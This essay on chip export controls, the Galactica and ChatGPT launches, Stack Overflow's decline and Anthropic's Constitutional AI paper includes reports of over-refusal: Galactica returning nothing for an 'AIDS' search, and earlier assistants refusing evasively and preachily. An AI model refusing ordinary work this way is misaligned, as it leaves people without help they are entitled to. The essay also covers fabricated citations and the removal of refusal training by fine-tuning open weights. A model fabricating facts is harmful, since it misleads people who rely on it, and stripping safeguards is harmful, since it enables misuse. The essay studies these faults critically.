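Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing any. The Bureau issued a rule in November 2026 to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing restrictions, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

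Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million, on the same scale as the 2022 threshold of 4,800 for a single chip. That is equivalent to 2,500 chips at the old threshold, or fewer of today's chips. The Bureau counts linked data centres together if they work as a unified whole, so a provider can't avoid the limit by pooling several smaller sites.

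Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could end up elsewhere. It formally scrapped most of a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some models' weights. Eshoo had asked officials to consider a similar idea in 2022.

### How far behind China is

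Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

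The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Kimi K3 (July 2026), were 130 days and 95 days behind at release, respectively. If the controls were hurting China more each year, as Allen expected, the gap at release should have been growing.

Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years with a single set of benchmarks. Their own impression still supports the trend. They thought hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed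 models at a little over four months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Raschka compares public models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends heavily on chips.

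By Kendler's standard of the largest possible lead, three months is a poor result after four years of controls. The controls may still have had an effect, because without them Chinese companies might have caught up completely or moved ahead. Things other than access to chips also matter. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on the same date, although Amazon could buy any chips it wanted.

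The small gap fits two explanations. Chinese companies may have learned to do more with less computing power, in which case tighter controls will achieve little. Or they may have kept up partly by using American chips in other countries, in which case the controls failed because companies could get round them. The November 2026 rule had been in force for only two weeks when Raschka made his estimate. If the rule works and the gap widens during 2027, that would favour the second explanation.

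## Galactica, ChatGPT and Constitutional AI: putting language models before the public

In November 2022, Meta and OpenAI opened free demos of large language models two weeks apart. Both models sometimes made things up. Meta closed the Galactica demo within days, while OpenAI's ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

### Galactica

Meta built Galactica to help scientists cope with more literature than anyone could read. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) described five sizes of the model, the largest with 120 billion parameters. They trained it on about four passes through 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific material. About 48 million papers made up 83% of this material, and the rest included code, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. Most developers used far more text and chose it less carefully, and Taylor and colleagues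 wanted to know whether a small, selected collection could work as well.

Taylor and colleagues thought a language model like Galactica could write reviews and encyclopedia articles itself, whereas search engines only point to ones that people have written. They thought this would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

| Test | Galactica (120 billion) | Other models |
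|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 well-known equations from their names | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| Products of chemical reactions | 43.1% | GPT-3: 35.1% |
| MMLU maths questions | 41.3% | Chinchilla: 35.7% |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8%; Minerva, a PaLM fine-tuned for maths: 33.6% |
| Biomedical facts | 8.0% | BLOOM: 9.7% |
| TruthfulQA (817 questions testing truthfulness) | 26% | OPT: 21%; BLOOM: 19% |

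Most of these scores were good for 2022 but too low for a reference work. Galactica got almost a third of the equations wrong, including almost two-thirds of the economics equations. Taylor and colleagues wrote that developers needed some way to check a model's output, which they called "critical for production applications", but they left it to future work.

References were a particular risk because Galactica predicted paper titles much as it predicted any other text. Taylor and colleagues had also tried identifying papers by codes, but they chose titles because the model then cited the right paper more often, although smaller versions were more likely to invent a title than a code.

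Meta opened the demo on 15 November. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, tweeted that Galactica would turn a typed prompt into "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022). Michael Black, a computer scientist, tried it on subjects he knew and tweeted that every answer was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative" (quoted in CCStartup's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled*, 2022). The blog AI Weirdness asked for the officially approved medical uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings, and Galactica listed leg ulcers and nerve pain. Black's test is more worrying, because he could spot the errors only by already knowing the answers, whereas no scientist would be fooled by the Bigfoot prompt.

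The demo also refused some reasonable searches, a serious fault in a tool for scientists. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that searching for "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November, and LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported a better argument from him, that Galactica was a demo rather than a finished product and would help a scientist much as driver assistance helps a driver. But a driver can see the car leaving its lane, while a reader has to look up a reference to find out that it doesn't exist. The argument also fits badly with his tweet on launch day.

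Galactica's lead author, Ross Taylor, conceded more in a comment that Willison quoted a year later. He wrote that a team of eight had been overstretched and had released a base model (one not further trained to answer people) "without checks", assuming that four disclaimers about false output would be enough. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the public had expected a product when Meta was sharing research. She also said that Galactica made things up less than other models did. The TruthfulQA scores support that last claim only weakly, since Galactica still got about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

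Clark did not mention Galactica in issues 309 to 312.

### ChatGPT and learning from the public

OpenAI had put more work into how its model answered people. ChatGPT was a sibling model to InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes*, trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the AI, with suggestions from a model. They then ranked alternative answers from the chatbot, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF.

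OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview", saying it wanted users' feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. It claimed that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, but warned that ChatGPT could still give plausible but wrong answers and that this would be hard to fix.

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI argued that developers have to learn from real use because testing before release can't predict every use or abuse of a model. This argument follows from the idea of a capability overhang, since millions of users will find a model's hidden abilities faster than the company's own testers.

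Meta could have made the same argument. Taylor wrote that one purpose of the Galactica demo was to see what scientists would ask, partly to collect material for RLHF. ChatGPT probably stayed online because OpenAI had done its RLHF before the launch and was offering a chatbot, whereas Meta had promised scientific papers. The more general weakness of iterative deployment is that the company learns from it while other people have to deal with some of the problems, as the volunteers who run Stack Overflow did within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

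### Stack Overflow and the digital commons

In December 2022 Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Clark quoted the site's reasons in *Import AI 312*. Too few of the answers were correct. Users were posting them by the thousand, and often only someone who knew the subject and read closely could tell that an answer was bad. This had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who check quality. Black had run into the same problem with Galactica while checking only a handful of answers.

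Stack Overflow moderators could punish users for posting ChatGPT's output even if the post would otherwise have been acceptable, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. Although the ban was initially called temporary, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still forbids all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer that the user wrote.

Clark saw the episode as a "tragedy of the commons", in which people each gain a little from a shared resource and together ruin it. He compared the bad answers to mine tailings, the waste from extracting ore, poured into "the common digital river". He expected more cases like it, but thought AI systems might be better than people within a few years.

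Clark had raised a broader worry in issue 307 about GitHub Copilot, a code-writing tool trained on public GitHub code. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, was considering a lawsuit over Copilot, which he later brought. He argued that Copilot removes information about who wrote a piece of code and under what licence, so its users can't comply with the licence. He also expected it to draw programmers away from the forums and mailing lists that keep open-source projects going. Clark agreed that Copilot might "starve" the digital commons in this way, and added that it might also "poison" the commons if people put its output back into public code and lowered the average quality.

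A loss of questions is a harder problem for a site than bad answers, which it can ban, because it can't make people ask. There is also better evidence for it. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), an early version of which appeared as *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), examined the decline on Stack Overflow. Weekly posts there fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Some of that might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared the site with four others that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Relative to those, activity fell by about 16% on average and by 25% at the end of May 2023, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found similar declines for questions alone,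 14% on average and 28% by May.

ChatGPT may not be the only cause of the decline. *Unraveling the Impact* examined the ban and found that people posted fewer questions and answers afterwards, and that fewer newcomers contributed. The answers that remained got more upvotes. Because the ban came so soon after ChatGPT's launch, a simple comparison of activity before and after November 2022 captures the effects of both.

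Online communities haven't all declined, either. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, and suggested that social ties had protected them. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) looked at communities whose questions a model could answer directly, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. People seem to have gone less often to a site that mainly offered answers, but kept going to places where they could talk to each other.

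Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at which questions had disappeared from Stack Overflow. They had an AI system grade a sample of 54,600 Python questions posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before ChatGPT and were under 7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Because the total was shrinking, the larger share doesn't mean that people asked a greater number of advanced questions than before. The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that Stack Overflow already covered heavily, where a model trained on the site should do best.

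If the archive had already answered most of the missing questions, readers have lost little so far. The danger is greater for new tools, because nobody has asked the easy questions about them yet. AI developers also have a stake in this, since several earlier language models were trained on Stack Overflow's network of sites, and OpenAI signed a deal with the company in 2024 to use its content.

The evidence for poisoning is weaker. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found no significant change in how users voted on posts after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that quality had held up. That could mean Clark was too worried about poisoning, or that the ban worked.

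### Releasing the weights

Meta could close Galactica's demo because it ran on Meta's computers, but the weights Meta had published stayed available. The model's download page, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination" and that training on good academic text doesn't prevent this. The page showed 701 downloads in a month, long after the demo closed.

Clark had discussed this kind of release in issue 307, where he placed Stability AI at "one extreme end of the spectrum" because it gave away the weights of Stable Diffusion and planned to sell services built on them. The company had just raised $101 million and said more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model. Five weeks later, in issue 311, Clark reported that Apple had made Stable Diffusion run much faster on its own chips. He took this as a sign that companies that publish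 their weights may get free engineering help from much larger ones.

Clark thought CarperAI's planned language model was a bigger step because, unlike open models such as BLOOM, it would be trained on enough data for its size and with RLHF. He expected it to be easily the most capable language model on the open internet, available to researchers and to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) provides some experimental support for his concern about misuse. It reports that a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful became more harmful as training went on, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests. RLHF can also teach a model to refuse such requests, but someone who has the weights can undo that by fine-tuning the model again.

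Open weights also weaken the case for learning from public use. When users find a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT, OpenAI can change the model for everyone. A developer that has published weights can release a better version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. In February 2023, Meta tried a compromise by making researchers apply for access to its next language model, Llama. LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol at our face" over Galactica. A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

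### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's paper dealt with an earlier stage, training a model to refuse harmful requests before release. The company's previous assistants had learned to refuse too bluntly because the crowdworkers who compared answers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The models sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead. They also wanted to base its behaviour on rules people could read, since nobody can make sense of tens of thousands of individual human judgements.

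The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, they gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a language model had written the rest. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer according to a written principle, and it replied that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. The researchers ran these two steps four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles. They fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

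In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate AI, the feedback model, chose between them according to a principle, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Bai and colleagues used the feedback model's probabilities as labels, so if it gave the first answer a 70% chance of being better, the label was 0.7 rather than 1. They combined these 182,831 AI judgements with 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, and trained a preference model to predict both. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

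Crowdworkers then compared 24 versions of the models, making 10,274 judgements of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. They found the constitutional models significantly more harmless than models trained on human judgements of harm, and about as harmless or more so at any given level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had used no human labels for harm, and reported that the constitutional models were "virtually never evasive".

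The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. But the older method's model was trained on judgements from a period when workers simply picked the more harmless answer, so it had learned to give evasive answers that the new test penalised. It would have been fairer to train that model on new human judgements collected under the new instructions.

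Other results suggest that the written reasoning mattered less than the method's name implies. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they skipped the criticism and rewrote their answers directly. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers, although the researchers thought it made them more varied. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

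Bai and colleagues warned that their own method could lead developers, needing less human feedback, to release models that people have hardly observed, with faults nobody has foreseen. But they said they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it, and that fewer people would have to spend their days provoking a model into saying vile things. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A short list of principles is much easier to inspect than a mass of labels, but somebody still has to test the finished model to see how it applies those principles to unusual requests.

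Someone also has to choose the principles. A month before the paper came out, in a passage Willison quoted, Clark predicted "endless political battles" over which biases a model should display. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had picked their 16 principles ad hoc for research, and thought a wider group of people should revise them.

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but the version it published in January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, rather than a short list of rules. Anthropic said Claude itself uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible answers, much as the 2022 models used the 16 principles.
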